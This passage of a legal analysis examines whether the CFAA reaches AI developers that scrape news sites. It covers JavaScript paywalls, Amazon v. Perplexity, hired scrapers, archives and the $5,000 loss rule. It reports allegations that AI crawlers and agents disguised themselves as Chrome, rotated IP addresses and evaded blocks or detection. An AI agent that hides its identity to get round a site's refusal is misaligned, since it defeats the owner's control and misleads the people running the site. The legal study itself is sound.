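The CFAA gives the Courier very little protection here. The Act covers information that someone obtains from a computer, but the Courier's server sends the information without checking who asked for it, and only then does the script hide it on the visitor's own machine. *Healthcare Advocates* supports this reading, since Kelly found no violation where a server had supplied pages it was supposed to withhold.

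AI developers may have obtained many paywalled articles by this route. Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic in November 2025 that Common Crawl had given AI companies a "back door" to paywalled articles from major news sites, according to Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'*. The archive contains millions of such articles, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Rich Skrenta (2025), Common Crawl's executive director, denied in *Setting the Record Straight* that Common Crawl goes behind paywalls, logs in to websites or uses any method to evade restrictions.

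Both accounts could be accurate. Lindahl replied to Nayak that some paywalls "aren't paywalls if you don't execute javascript", the language the paywall scripts are written in. He said that unless a publisher blocks the crawler in robots.txt, the crawler will not detect the paywall. A server can therefore send an article to any program that requests it, even if readers must pay for it. This is a difficulty for a plaintiff, who must prove that access without authorisation was intentional.

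Two publishers' trade bodies have since written to Common Crawl to object. The News/Media Alliance did so in spring 2026 (News/Media Alliance, *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*), and in June Digital Content Next demanded that Common Crawl stop scraping paywalled and subscriber-only material (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). After these letters, Common Crawl can hardly claim not to know about the paywalls. A judge who followed *hiQ* might still find that a letter cannot make it unauthorized to access a page that the server sends to everyone.

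The Courier can fix the problem by having its server check for a subscription before it sends the full text. GleanBot would then receive only the opening paragraphs. A search engine's crawler would too, unless the Courier made an exception for it.

### Bots in disguise

Any rule that depends on a bot's name gives its operator a reason to lie about it. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites and sells protection against bots, described how this happens in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025). Its customers had complained that Perplexity could still reach their pages after they had disallowed its crawlers in robots.txt and blocked them by name. Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, told all bots to stay away, and blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. It then asked Perplexity about the sites and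 received detailed answers.

Cloudflare found that after a site blocked Perplexity's bots, requests continued under the name of Chrome on a Mac, from changing IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list. It counted three to six million of these disguised requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million under a declared name. In the same test, ChatGPT's fetcher stopped after reading robots.txt, and also when it was blocked. Four months later, OpenAI withdrew its commitment to robots.txt for the fetcher.

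Perplexity replied that its software fetches pages only when users ask for them, and that Cloudflare had mistaken unrelated traffic from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service Perplexity occasionally uses, for Perplexity's own, according to The Verge Today's *Perplexity stealth crawling cloudflare ai bots report*. This might explain the daily totals, but not how Perplexity could describe brand-new pages that had blocked its declared crawlers, or why requests on behalf of users would need to be identified as coming from Chrome.

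Publishers have made similar accusations in court, still unproven. In December 2025 the New York Times alleged that Perplexity had ignored its robots.txt file, circumvented a "hard-block", and made more than 175,000 attempts to reach its site in August 2025, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Times Sues Perplexity AI in Latest IP Case* (2025). That total includes any failed attempts, so the alleged circumvention matters more. Avery Williams, a lawyer at McKool Smith, told Bloomberg Government that getting round technical barriers could support a CFAA claim. In July 2026 News Corp sued the search company Brave, alleging that it masks its crawlers so that publishers cannot detect or block them, according to Tani's *News Corp accuses search engine Brave of AI copyright infringement* (2026).

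In its brief supporting Amazon, the News/Media Alliance argued that authorisation depends on accurate identification, so a company that has been told to stay out does not gain permission by pretending to be someone else. It said hacking includes "misrepresentation, camouflage, or subterfuge" as well as breaking through a barrier. The Alliance accused Perplexity of disguising its shopping assistant as an ordinary browser, and of releasing an update to avoid detection once Amazon had learned to recognise it. It added that disguised bots raise publishers' costs and distort the audience figures that advertisers rely on. The Ninth Circuit's ruling did not reach the Alliance's legal argument about disguised bots.

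The main reply is that a site open to anonymous visitors does not limit permission to particular kinds of visitor, such as Chrome users or humans. Kerr bases this point on the web's technical standards, under which any person or bot may send a request and the server responds without asking for credentials. If permission does not depend on the visitor's identity, lying about that identity does not take permission away. The Alliance partly accepts this by leaving open pages out of its proposed rule.

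The reply is convincing if the Courier only has a robots.txt file, because GleanBot would have received the article under its own name. It is less convincing if the Courier blocks GleanBot by name, because GleanBot then needs the lie to get the article. In the cases about false accounts, a lie mattered when it got the visitor past a refusal. The Courier could ask a court to extend this to an open page, but a judge who followed *hiQ* would probably say the refusal was only a ban.

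A disguise matters most if the Courier shows the full text only to subscribers and a search engine's crawler. Suppose GleanBot sends the crawler's name and receives the whole footbridge article. The developer has done something close to using another person's login, because the Courier had authorised only particular visitors and no anonymous visitor could have read the article. The developer's best defence would be that a name anyone can type is not a credential, although Bryson rejected a similar argument about email checks.

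The Courier can make this defence harder by checking that the request comes from an address the search company publishes as its own. Cloudflare also describes a proposed standard, Web Bot Auth, under which a bot signs its requests cryptographically, and says that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent already uses it. GleanBot could copy another bot's name but not its signature. A developer that stole the signing key would look much like one that stole a password. Signatures would not help with an article that the Courier leaves open to human readers, though, because GleanBot could send unsigned requests and pose as a human reader.

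## Who accessed the publisher's computer

A publisher that proves it restricted access to its computer must also prove that the AI developer accessed it. Subsection (a)(2) punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer and "thereby obtains" information, so it doesn't cover a developer that gets an article without unlawfully accessing a computer. In most of the scraping cases so far, nobody disputed access because the defendant's software had visited the plaintiff's site. But AI developers also get text from archives, resellers, pirate libraries and their own users. The first federal appeals court to consider how the Act applies to an AI agent decided the case on the question of access and ruled against the website owner.

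### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser that runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome does. It comes with an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can search Amazon's store for a product and buy it through the customer's account.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not enter its store, and it repeated this when the Assistant appeared there anyway. Much of the dispute concerned the user-agent string, the short text a browser sends to identify itself to a website. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon said it could have blocked the Assistant if the string had identified it, and Perplexity decided not to send such a string. Amazon tried technical blocks, and in late 2025 it sent a cease-and-desist letter. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026)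 reports that Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying.

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity in the federal trial court in San Francisco under subsection (a)(2) and California's CDAFA. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of the store while the case continued, though she thought the question was close. She reasoned mostly about permission, following *Power Ventures*. She said little about access beyond finding that the Assistant collected customers' private account information and that Perplexity's servers received it. Kieran McCarthy, writing on Eric Goldman's blog, called her decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the Act to this kind of technology.

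The injunction never took effect. On 17 March, the day it was due to start, two Ninth Circuit judges paused it until the appeal was over, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). Three other judges heard the appeal on 11 June. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026) reports that they pushed back on Perplexity's argument that its agent gets its authorisation from the user, and that they struggled with both sides' positions. On 4 August they ruled for Perplexity on access. Judge Milan Smith's opinion vacated the injunction because Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers.

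### What the Assistant sends, and to whom

The ruling depends on the order in which messages travel when a customer asks the Assistant to find something:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon's server, which sends it to the customer's computer.
2. The Assistant, which runs inside the browser, takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers work out the next move and send instructions back to the Assistant.
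4. The Assistant carries out the move on the page, and the browser sends any resulting request to Amazon.

Amazon therefore receives requests only from the customer's browser. When the customer logs in, the password stays on the customer's device, and Amazon gives the browser a cookie that identifies the customer on later visits, as it would with Chrome or Firefox. The judges took much of this from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), and said that EFF had described the system more clearly than anyone else.

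They first considered whether Perplexity itself communicated directly with Amazon's servers, which it did not. They then considered Amazon's stronger argument, that Perplexity had used the Assistant as a tool to access the servers. According to ZwillGen, Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser feature that fills in a customer's address, and Amazon replied that no such feature takes instructions from its maker's servers about where to go next.

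The judges relied on *Van Buren*, where the Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system or a part of it. Perplexity received pictures of pages and sent back instructions, and Smith wrote that those activities "by themselves" did not mean Perplexity had gained entry. The customer had entered the system using the Assistant.

The remaining possibility was that the Assistant had accessed Amazon's computers on its own account. Smith answered that, however advanced the Assistant is, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and he took "whoever" to mean a person, citing a dictionary and a definition from the federal code's chapter on firearms. AI companies will probably quote this passage often, but it helps them less than it seems to, because the definition he cited includes corporations. A company that sends software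 from its own machines into someone else's computer can still be the person who accessed it.

### The precedents and the rule of lenity

*Power Ventures* was the obvious obstacle because Power had also acted for users who wanted its help. Smith distinguished the case as a ruling mainly about authorisation, but its facts suggest a stronger reason to do so. Facebook had blocked Power's IP address, so it must have been receiving requests from Power's machines as well as from the browsers of Power's users.

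The judges also discussed *Meta Platforms v. BrandTotal*, in which a California trial court held that a browser extension called UpVoice did not access Meta's servers. People installed the extension, and it collected data that Meta had already sent to their computers. Smith accepted that the Assistant does more than collect data passively. But Perplexity's servers had no more contact with Amazon than BrandTotal's extension had with Meta, and Ropes & Gray thinks this fact decided the case.

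The location of the machine that sends the request cannot be the only test, though. Someone who takes over a stranger's computer and uses it to break into a bank has surely accessed the bank's system, even if the bank's logs show only the stranger's machine. Comet differs because its user asked the Assistant to do the task. The judges evidently thought this mattered, but they did not say how many of the decisions a company can make before the access becomes its own. Goldman expects later courts to look closely at what the makers of agents do, and to hold them responsible if they cross a line that is still unclear.

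The rule of lenity supported the result, because Amazon's theory could have exposed customers to prosecution for switching on the Assistant. Smith also thought the theory would extend the Act far beyond its purpose of preventing computer break-ins.

The California claim failed for the same reason, though the reasoning is harder to follow. The CDAFA defines access to include instructing a computer or causing input to it, and it also covers anyone who "causes" a computer to be accessed. Perplexity's servers send instructions that end in clicks on Amazon's pages, so those words seem to fit Perplexity fairly well. The judges agreed that the definition is broader but held, as Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains, that liability still depends on who accesses the computer or causes the access, which they found was the user.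 California's state courts have the final word on the statute's meaning and could read it differently.

Amazon also had weak evidence that it needed an injunction. The judges called the harm from a worse shopping experience abstract, and thought customers who chose the Assistant would blame the Assistant for it. They found the evidence of security risks limited. Smith added that barring the Assistant would leave shoppers with fewer options and hold back a new technology without good reason.

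The court decided only what "access" means under the CFAA, as applied to the Assistant on Amazon's site, on the evidence gathered for a preliminary injunction. It did not decide whose permission counts or whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, including tort law. Trial courts in New York don't have to follow the ruling.

### Whether a reader can pass on access

The News/Media Alliance had argued to the court that customers cannot "pass along" their access to a bot once the website's owner has told the bot's operator to stay out. In its view, the right to authorise visitors belongs to the owner under ordinary contract and agency law, so a reader may bring an AI company's agent through a paywall only if the publisher has reached an agreement with that company.

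The Alliance's reasons were commercial as well as legal. Publishers earn money from human readers through subscriptions and advertising. They also sell licences to companies that want their articles, and a company that can get the articles through its users' subscriptions has less reason to buy a licence. The Alliance thought that if courts let agents in based on a user's permission, publishers would lose their means of telling human readers from bots.

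EFF and several other organisations, including Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had filed a brief for Perplexity three weeks before the Alliance filed one for Amazon. The two briefs disagreed about where Perplexity's Assistant runs. The Alliance told the court that the bot "runs on Perplexity's servers" and obtains information from Amazon's. EFF said that the Assistant runs on the user's computer and that only Perplexity's AI models run on its servers. The judges accepted EFF's account.

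In EFF's view, the user is the only visitor, so nobody passes access to anyone else. EFF warned that if toolmakers were responsible for their users' visits, websites could forbid password managers or the screen readers that blind people use. It cited Facebook's 2020 threat of liability under anti-hacking laws against the developers of the Friendly Social Browser, which changes how Facebook looks for people who use the browser.

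The Alliance may still be right about who can give permission, since the court did not reach that question. But its argument depends on there being a second visitor to whom the reader hands over access, and the court found only one visitor. If that visitor is the reader, only the reader needs permission, and a paying subscriber has it. A newspaper can forbid subscribers to use agents, but a subscriber who broke that term would usually only be in breach of contract. Goldman asks whether Amazon might now sue its users. A newspaper would be very reluctant to sue its subscribers.

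If a subscriber asks Comet to summarise an investigation behind Newsday's paywall, Newsday's server sends the article to the subscriber, and the Assistant sends a picture of it to Perplexity. An AI company that kept such pictures from enough readers could gradually collect much of a newspaper's paid archive without, on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, ever accessing the newspaper's computer. Nothing in the ruling suggests that Perplexity does this with articles. If a company did, the newspaper would have to rely on copyright or some other claim.

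### The case since August

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 August to reconsider its ruling. According to MLex (2026), Amazon argued that the judges had failed to defer to the trial court's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. The court denied the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

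Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something contradicted by how its own servers behaved, and that it relies more on contract law than on hacking law. The appeal depended on a technical description in which Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. If Amazon can prove that the description was wrong on that point, it could revive its CFAA claim.

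Amazon had meanwhile begun blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that it keeps people's passwords in secure storage, where Muse can use them but not see them. Where an agent runs may matter more than whether it can see the password. An agent that logged in from its maker's servers would look much more like Power's service than like Comet.

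### The developer's own crawler

When OpenAI's GPTBot copies a newspaper's site for training, OpenAI accesses the newspaper's server. No reader asked for the page, and OpenAI runs the crawler for its own purposes. GPTBot is a tool, and a corporation can be the person who uses it. Renting the machines from a cloud provider shouldn't change who accessed the server, since the provider does not decide which sites to visit.

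A publisher may still have trouble proving who ran a crawler. A disguised bot does not identify its owner, and a company accused of running one can blame someone else, as Perplexity did. The publisher may need the developer's records, which it can demand only after its suit survives a motion to dismiss.

### Live retrieval for a user

Live retrieval falls between the crawler and the browser agent. When someone asks ChatGPT about last night's council vote, OpenAI's servers use a fetcher called ChatGPT-User to request the report from the local paper's website. A person starts the process, as with Comet, but the company's servers communicate directly with the publisher's. Ropes & Gray thinks this design may lead to a different result, and Wilson Sonsini advises companies that make AI agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and other people's websites. No appeals court has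 decided the question.

A developer would say that the user still accesses the page and the fetcher only saves a few clicks. Copyright law offers some support. Goldman compares the Amazon ruling with the Cablevision case, in which the Second Circuit held in 2008 that customers who pressed the button on a remote video recorder made the copies stored on the cable company's equipment. That precedent comes from the appeals court that covers New York, but it interprets a different statute. Six years later, the Supreme Court rejected the argument of Aereo, a company that streamed broadcast television to subscribers, that it merely supplied equipment for them to use.

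The publisher seems to have the better argument. Comet's user sends the Assistant to Amazon, while a person who asks a chatbot a question often doesn't know which sites it will visit, because the company's software chooses them. *Power Ventures* also supports the publisher's argument, because Power was liable even though its users had asked for its service.

Who accessed the computer matters most for subscriber pages, because if an article is free, a publisher that proves access would still face the reasoning in *hiQ*. Suppose an AI service invites readers to link their newspaper accounts, then logs in from its own servers to answer their questions, and the newspaper writes to the service to withdraw permission. The service would then be a visitor separate from the reader, and a court would have to decide the question the Alliance raised, whether the reader's consent is still enough after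 the publisher has refused. In the Ninth Circuit, *Power Ventures* already favours the publisher on that question.

### Hired scrapers

A developer can also pay a contractor to copy a site. The contractor plainly accesses the publisher's server, but the developer will argue that it never accessed the server itself. Booking.com and its sister companies made that argument against Ryanair after their outside vendors scraped Ryanair's site.

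Judge Bryson did not accept the use of a vendor as a complete defence. He allowed Ryanair to argue that a company is liable under the CFAA if it directs, encourages or induces someone else's unauthorised access, and he left the jury to decide whether the travel companies had done so. In July 2024 the jury found that Booking.com had induced a third party to enter protected parts of Ryanair's site without authorisation and with intent to defraud. The verdict was later overturned, but Bryson's ruling on vendors did not depend on it.

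The rule makes practical sense, because otherwise any company could avoid the Act by hiring a contractor to access the website. The statute's text gives the rule less support, since subsection (a)(2) covers whoever accesses the computer. A separate criminal provision punishes accomplices, and Nosal was convicted under it for his former colleagues' searches, but it does not create civil claims. In *Central Bank of Denver* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to assume that a law allowing people to sue a wrongdoer also allows them to sue those who helped.

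A publisher can reply that the CFAA also forbids conspiring to commit its offences, and that the right to sue covers a violation of any part of the section. It can also argue that a developer that orders a particular intrusion does more than help, since the contractor acts on the developer's instructions.

The Amazon ruling does not necessarily undermine Bryson's approach, even though the court found no access by Perplexity, whose servers directed every step the Assistant took. The intruders in Ryanair's case were working for travel companies that Ryanair had already told to stay out, while Comet's users were shopping for themselves in a store that welcomed them as customers.

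How much the developer knew would matter too. A contract requiring a vendor to collect Newsday's subscriber articles using purchased accounts is good evidence of inducement. An order for "two million recent news articles" that doesn't specify a source is much weaker evidence, because the developer could say it expected the vendor to use licensed or open sources.

### Datasets that someone else compiled

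Common Crawl offers its archive to everyone for free. A developer that downloads a newspaper's articles from there accesses the computer that hosts the archive and obtains information from it, but the people who run that computer invite the download, and the developer never contacts the newspaper's server. The developer's own access was therefore authorised, whatever Common Crawl's bot did when it visited the newspaper's site.

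Under Judge Kelly's ruling in *Healthcare Advocates*, the newspaper would not lose merely because it doesn't own the archive's computers. But its claim would still fail because the developer did not access a computer unlawfully.

The Act does not make a developer liable for accepting articles it knows someone else took unlawfully, though the newspaper might argue that it does. Under subsection (a)(2), the person who accesses the computer must also be the one who obtains the information through that access. Elsewhere in the Act, Congress banned trafficking in passwords and threatening to expose data taken from a computer, but it did not ban receiving the data. A court applying the rule of lenity would be unlikely to add that ban. Many people, including reporters, receive leaked information, and newspapers would not want that to become a federal crime.

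The copy of Bing's index that Microsoft allegedly gave OpenAI raises the same difficulty. If Bing's crawler had permission to visit, Microsoft obtained the pages lawfully, and giving them to OpenAI was a use of information, which *Van Buren* leaves outside the Act. The Seattle Times and Newsday also allege that Microsoft built special crawlers for OpenAI, which could support a stronger theory. A crawler that visits a site on OpenAI's instructions resembles the vendors in *Ryanair* more than an archive, although the newspapers would still have to show that the crawler got past a gate. The same would be true if a developer asked an archive to collect a particular publisher's subscriber pages before downloading them.

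It is hard to tell from outside who accessed a publisher's computer. An article that a chatbot can recite may have reached the developer through its own crawler, Common Crawl, a reseller, or more than one of these, and the recited text looks the same in each case. A CFAA plaintiff has to find at least one unlawful visit that it can attribute to the developer.

### Pirated books

*Kadrey v. Meta* raised the question of whether downloading from pirate libraries meets the access element of California's law, the CDAFA. The novelist Richard Kadrey, the comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors had sued Meta in San Francisco for training its Llama models on their books. They added a CDAFA claim when they learned that Meta had downloaded books from pirate libraries over peer-to-peer networks.

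In March 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed that claim. The authors had not alleged that Meta accessed their computers or servers, only that it took their data, in the form of their books. Without an intrusion into their computers, the claim amounted to a complaint about copying, and the federal Copyright Act displaces such state-law claims.

The authors lost under the CDAFA, which suited them better than the CFAA because it defines access more broadly and lets the owner of data sue as well as the owner of a computer. The Copyright Act would not displace a CFAA claim as it does state-law claims, because the CFAA is also a federal statute, but the authors would still have to identify a computer that Meta entered without permission. On a peer-to-peer network, the files come from the computers of strangers who have set their software to share them. Those strangers could let other people into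 their own machines even though they had no right to distribute the books.

Journal publishers can point to an actual intrusion by someone other than the AI developer, such as Sci-Hub's into Elsevier's servers. But a developer that later downloaded the same articles would have obtained them from Sci-Hub, which offered them to the public.

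## Loss, damage and what a court can award

A publisher that proves an AI developer entered its subscriber pages without permission still has no civil claim under the CFAA unless it also shows a loss of at least $5,000 within one year. The sum is small for a newspaper, but Congress defined loss in a way that leaves out most of the harm newspapers say AI companies cause them by taking their readers and licence fees. Ryanair persuaded a jury of everything else in its claim against Booking.com, but the claim failed because it had not shown the required loss.

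### What counts as loss

Under the statute, "loss" covers a victim's reasonable costs, such as those of dealing with the offence, finding out what was damaged, and returning data or a system to its earlier state. Lost revenue and other consequential costs count only if they arose "because of interruption of service". The statute defines "damage" separately as anything that impairs data, software or a system, or makes them less available.

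If a scraper copies a newspaper's archive and leaves the site running normally, the newspaper can count as loss what it paid to find out how the scraper got in, but not the revenue from subscribers who left because a chatbot now answers their questions from its articles. The Second Circuit took this view of lost profits in *Nexans Wires v. Sark-USA* (2006), about a company that said former insiders had passed its data to a competitor. That court covers New York, where most publishers have sued.

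In *Van Buren*, Justice Barrett wrote for the Supreme Court that the definitions of loss and damage focus on technological harms, such as corrupted files, and fit badly with a law against misusing information. The remark did not decide what a civil plaintiff may count as loss, because she was interpreting "exceeds authorized access" in a criminal case where nobody had to prove a $5,000 loss. Defendants and their supporters still rely on it. Rottman, Zycherman and Clary (2025), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, cite it as evidence that Congress was targeting hackers, and argue that nobody would call a person using their own working password a hacker.

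The remark leaves unclear whether a publisher has responded to a technological harm when it pays someone to investigate a scraper and finds every file intact. The wording of the Act suggests that it has, because Congress listed the cost of a damage assessment as a loss, and an assessment can find no damage. Older cases support this reading. In *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit accepted the hours Facebook's staff had spent investigating and responding to Power, and in *Healthcare Advocates*, Judge Kelly accepted a company president's time. Two trial judges have since considered the question in light of *Van Buren* and reached different answers.

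### The Ryanair verdict

Booking.com was the only defendant left when Ryanair's case reached a Delaware jury in July 2024. Donoghue and Fuga (2024) describe the unanimous verdict they won for the airline in *District Court Ruling Offers Insight into Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*. The jury found that the intrusion by Booking.com's vendor, Etraveli, had caused damage and loss. It found that the loss was at least $5,000 and awarded exactly $5,000 for economic harm.

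Kieran McCarthy points out in *Court Overturns a Bad Jury Verdict Against Scraping* that a real loss would hardly match the legal minimum to the cent. He blames the verdict on Judge Bryson's instructions. Bryson told the jurors that the cost of responding to an offence could count as a loss even if no technological harm had occurred, as long as the response was directed at such harm. The cost of investigating how an intruder got in would therefore count, but not the cost of investigating how it profited from the access. McCarthy calls this nonsensical and thinks it lets a company create its own loss by investigating a harm that never happened.

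That worry is fair, since a company annoyed with a rival can always pay someone to investigate. But Bryson's instruction follows the statute's list more closely than McCarthy acknowledges, and the Act covers only "reasonable" costs. The instruction also gives publishers a workable test. They can count hours spent reading server logs to trace a crawler toward their loss, but not hours spent prompting a chatbot to see which articles it can reproduce.

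In *Ryanair DAC v. Booking.com B.V.* (2025), Judge Bryson overturned the verdict in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware on 22 January. He rejected Booking.com's argument that an American law could not govern a dispute between an Irish airline and a Dutch website over computers in Europe. Ryanair had sold about five million flights to American customers in 2023, and he held that this was enough of a connection. A foreign newspaper with American readers could probably sue too. But he concluded that no reasonable jury could have found at least $5,000 in loss.

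Ryanair had claimed about $177,000 for the year from March 2022 to February 2023. It used a single percentage to calculate Booking.com's share of most costs. Online travel agents had sold 23 per cent of Ryanair's flights, and Booking.com had made 2.8 per cent of those agents' bookings.

| Cost | Ryanair's claim | Amount Bryson accepted | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online checks of customers' identities | $9,912 | $0 | Ryanair charged the customers for them |
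| Customer service staff | $112,000 | $0 | Ryanair could not show which calls concerned false data |
| Hosting for Shield, its anti-bot program | $5,361.67 | $2,457.72 at most | Ryanair had cost records for only half the year |
| Fees to Navitaire, which stores its bookings | $49,234 | $0 | Ryanair paid the same fee however a customer booked |

The customer service claim failed for lack of detail. Ryanair said it spent about $4 million a year on staff who dealt with travel agents' customers, and it attributed 2.8 per cent of that to Booking.com. Those customers also called about bad weather and changed flights, and Ryanair's technology chief had "no idea" what share of the inquiries concerned Booking.com. Booking.com had supplied email addresses and card details that did not belong to the passengers, and Bryson agreed that this was a technological harm. But the only evidence linking those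 false details to staff time was testimony about two online chats.

Bryson compared the Navitaire fees to free snacks. If an airline gives every passenger a snack, the cost of the snacks eaten by Booking.com's customers is not a cost of responding to hacking. He had said earlier in the case that such costs could count if the defendants' bots had materially increased Ryanair's server costs.

The Shield costs are the most useful part of the ruling for publishers, because Bryson accepted that running anti-bot software can be a loss. He counted only the work Shield did to protect the area behind the login, about 80 per cent of the total, and only Booking.com's 2.8 per cent share of that. Ryanair's records began on 29 August 2022, so it had none for the first half of its chosen year. Bryson refused its request to fill the gap with the average from later months, because Booking.com sold many more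 Ryanair flights in 2023 and Shield cost more to run when traffic rose. Hosting for the remaining six months cost $109,719.68, and 2.8 per cent of 80 per cent of that is $2,457.72.

Ryanair may have lost its verdict because of the one-year period it chose. The Act accepts any one-year period, and Ryanair's figure of $5,361.67 came from the twelve months after 29 August 2022, for which it had records. If it had claimed that year instead, and Booking.com's share had stayed at 2.8 per cent, the hosting costs alone would have passed the threshold. A publisher would do well to check which records it has before choosing its year.

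The fraud claim also failed because of the value of what Booking.com obtained. Under subsection (a)(4), if a defendant obtains only the use of a computer, that use must be worth more than $5,000 in a year. The jury found that Booking.com had obtained only the use of the login area. Ryanair pointed to its own profits on each flight, but a Booking.com executive testified that his company lost money on every Ryanair ticket. This minimum should not apply to a developer that copies a newspaper's archive, because the developer obtains articles as well as the use of a server.

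Ryanair appealed on the question of loss, but the Third Circuit never decided it. Humphries (2025), in *Ryanair and Booking.com reach tickets deal after long legal dispute*, reported for Reuters that the companies agreed in August 2025 to let Booking.com and its sister sites resell Ryanair's tickets, and that Ryanair said the deal ended all open litigation between them. According to Travel Extra, they dropped the appeal and left Bryson's ruling standing. The Third Circuit also did not decide Booking.com's argument that it had never acted without authorisation, so the court has still not said whether a free login and a letter are enough to make access unauthorised.

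### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

Judge Charles Breyer, who had let Craigslist's claim against 3Taps go ahead in 2013, took a stricter view of loss in March 2024. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, had published reports on hateful posts on X, formerly Twitter, and X said advertisers left as a result. X sued CCDH on several claims, including breach of contract and violation of the CFAA.

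The CFAA claim concerned Brandwatch, a company that analyses social media posts for customers. X alleged that CCDH had got into Brandwatch's system with a login borrowed from another nonprofit. X counted as loss the staff time and lawyers' fees it had spent investigating. Breyer held that these were not technological harm and dismissed the claim. His discussion, reprinted in HackerNoon's *X (Formerly Twitter) v CCDH* (2024), starts from the rule that courts should read this part of the Act narrowly because it is primarily a criminal law.

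X had also accused CCDH of breaking its terms by scraping posts, and at the hearing it offered to add new costs to that contract claim. According to the order, reproduced on FindLaw, X's lawyers cited dozens of hours of staff time (perhaps more than a hundred), anti-scraping measures costing tens of thousands of dollars or more, and the electricity and computing power X's servers used to answer the requests.

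Breyer did not believe the scraping could have led to such spending. CCDH had used X's own search function to collect 9,615 public posts from ten accounts, and had said so in its report, so X had little left to investigate and no private data to protect. He contrasted CCDH's scraping with large-scale commercial scraping, which can burden a site's servers.

Those comments were about what damage the parties to a contract could have foreseen, so they do not define loss under the CFAA, but they suggest how a publisher should present its costs. A disguised crawler that copies hundreds of thousands of subscriber articles leaves much to investigate, and its operator has usually not published a description of what it took. The Brandwatch ruling is a more difficult obstacle for a publisher, although the intrusion there was into another company's computers and a newspaper would be investigating its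 own.

X appealed. Ninth Circuit judges appeared sceptical of its case at the hearing, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned the contract damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. The court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026.

### A publisher's ledger

Suppose the fictional Millbrook Courier has moved its archive behind a subscriber login and told GleanBot's developer in writing to stay out. The developer opens accounts under false names and uses GleanBot to copy the archive. The Courier adds up what it thinks the episode cost over the next twelve months, and a judge who follows Bryson reviews each item.

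| Cost | Amount | Counts as loss | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 staff hours tracing GleanBot through the server logs, at $50 | $3,000 | $3,000 | The staff were finding out how the intruder got in |
| 40 staff hours testing which articles a chatbot repeats, at $50 | $2,000 | $0 | This concerns the use of the articles |
| Extra server costs from GleanBot's requests | $900 | $900 | GleanBot caused them, if the Courier's bills can show it |
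| New bot-blocking software | $8,000 | $400 | Half of its work protects the archive, and GleanBot made 10 per cent of the bot requests there |
| Lost subscriptions | $40,000 | $0 | The site never went down |
| Lost licence fees | $75,000 | $0 | Same reason |
| **Total** | **$128,900** | **$4,300** | |

The Courier's loss is $700 short of the $5,000 minimum, so it has no claim under the CFAA. Another 14 hours of work on the logs would have made up the difference, if the work was reasonable and someone recorded it. A judge who applied Breyer's Brandwatch ruling to staff time would count only $1,300 of the loss.

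Most newspapers buy bot-protection software to cover the whole site against all bots. If a publisher has to divide that cost, the share due to one developer's unlawful visits may be tiny, particularly if the software also protects free articles. If GleanBot had copied only free articles, a judge who thought it had permission to open them would count none of the cost, because there would be no offence to respond to.

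Combining losses would help only a little. The Act refers to loss "to 1 or more persons", so the Courier could probably add what its web host spent on the same intrusion. But only the government can add up losses from a related course of conduct that affected other computers, so two newspapers that sued together over intrusions into separate sites would have trouble combining theirs.

### Crawlers that overload a site

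Revenue lost through an interruption of service counts towards the $5,000, so if a crawler knocked the site offline, the Courier could claim the advertising and subscriptions it would have sold while readers could not load the page. It could also sue under subsection (a)(5), the damage provision. Paragraph (A) applies to anyone who knowingly sends a program or command and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Paragraphs (B) and (C) apply to people who access a computer without authorisation. Paragraph (B) covers those who recklessly cause damage, and (C) covers those who cause both damage and loss.

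Paragraph (A) suits publishers whose articles are free, because it requires the damage, rather than the access, to be "without authorization". An operator who is free to open a public page still has no permission to crash the server. But the plaintiff must prove that the operator meant to cause the damage.

QVC, the shopping channel, ran into that problem in *QVC v. Resultly*, which it filed in Philadelphia in 2014. Resultly's shopping app crawled QVC's site to collect product information. QVC alleged that the crawler sent up to 36,000 requests a minute and that the site suffered outages over two days. In 2015 the trial judge refused a preliminary injunction because QVC was unlikely to prove that Resultly had intended any harm. Resultly wanted shoppers to buy QVC's products through its app, and they could not do that while the site was down. Bryson dismissed one of Ryanair's claims for much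 the same reason. An AI developer could make the same argument, because its crawlers need the site to stay up.

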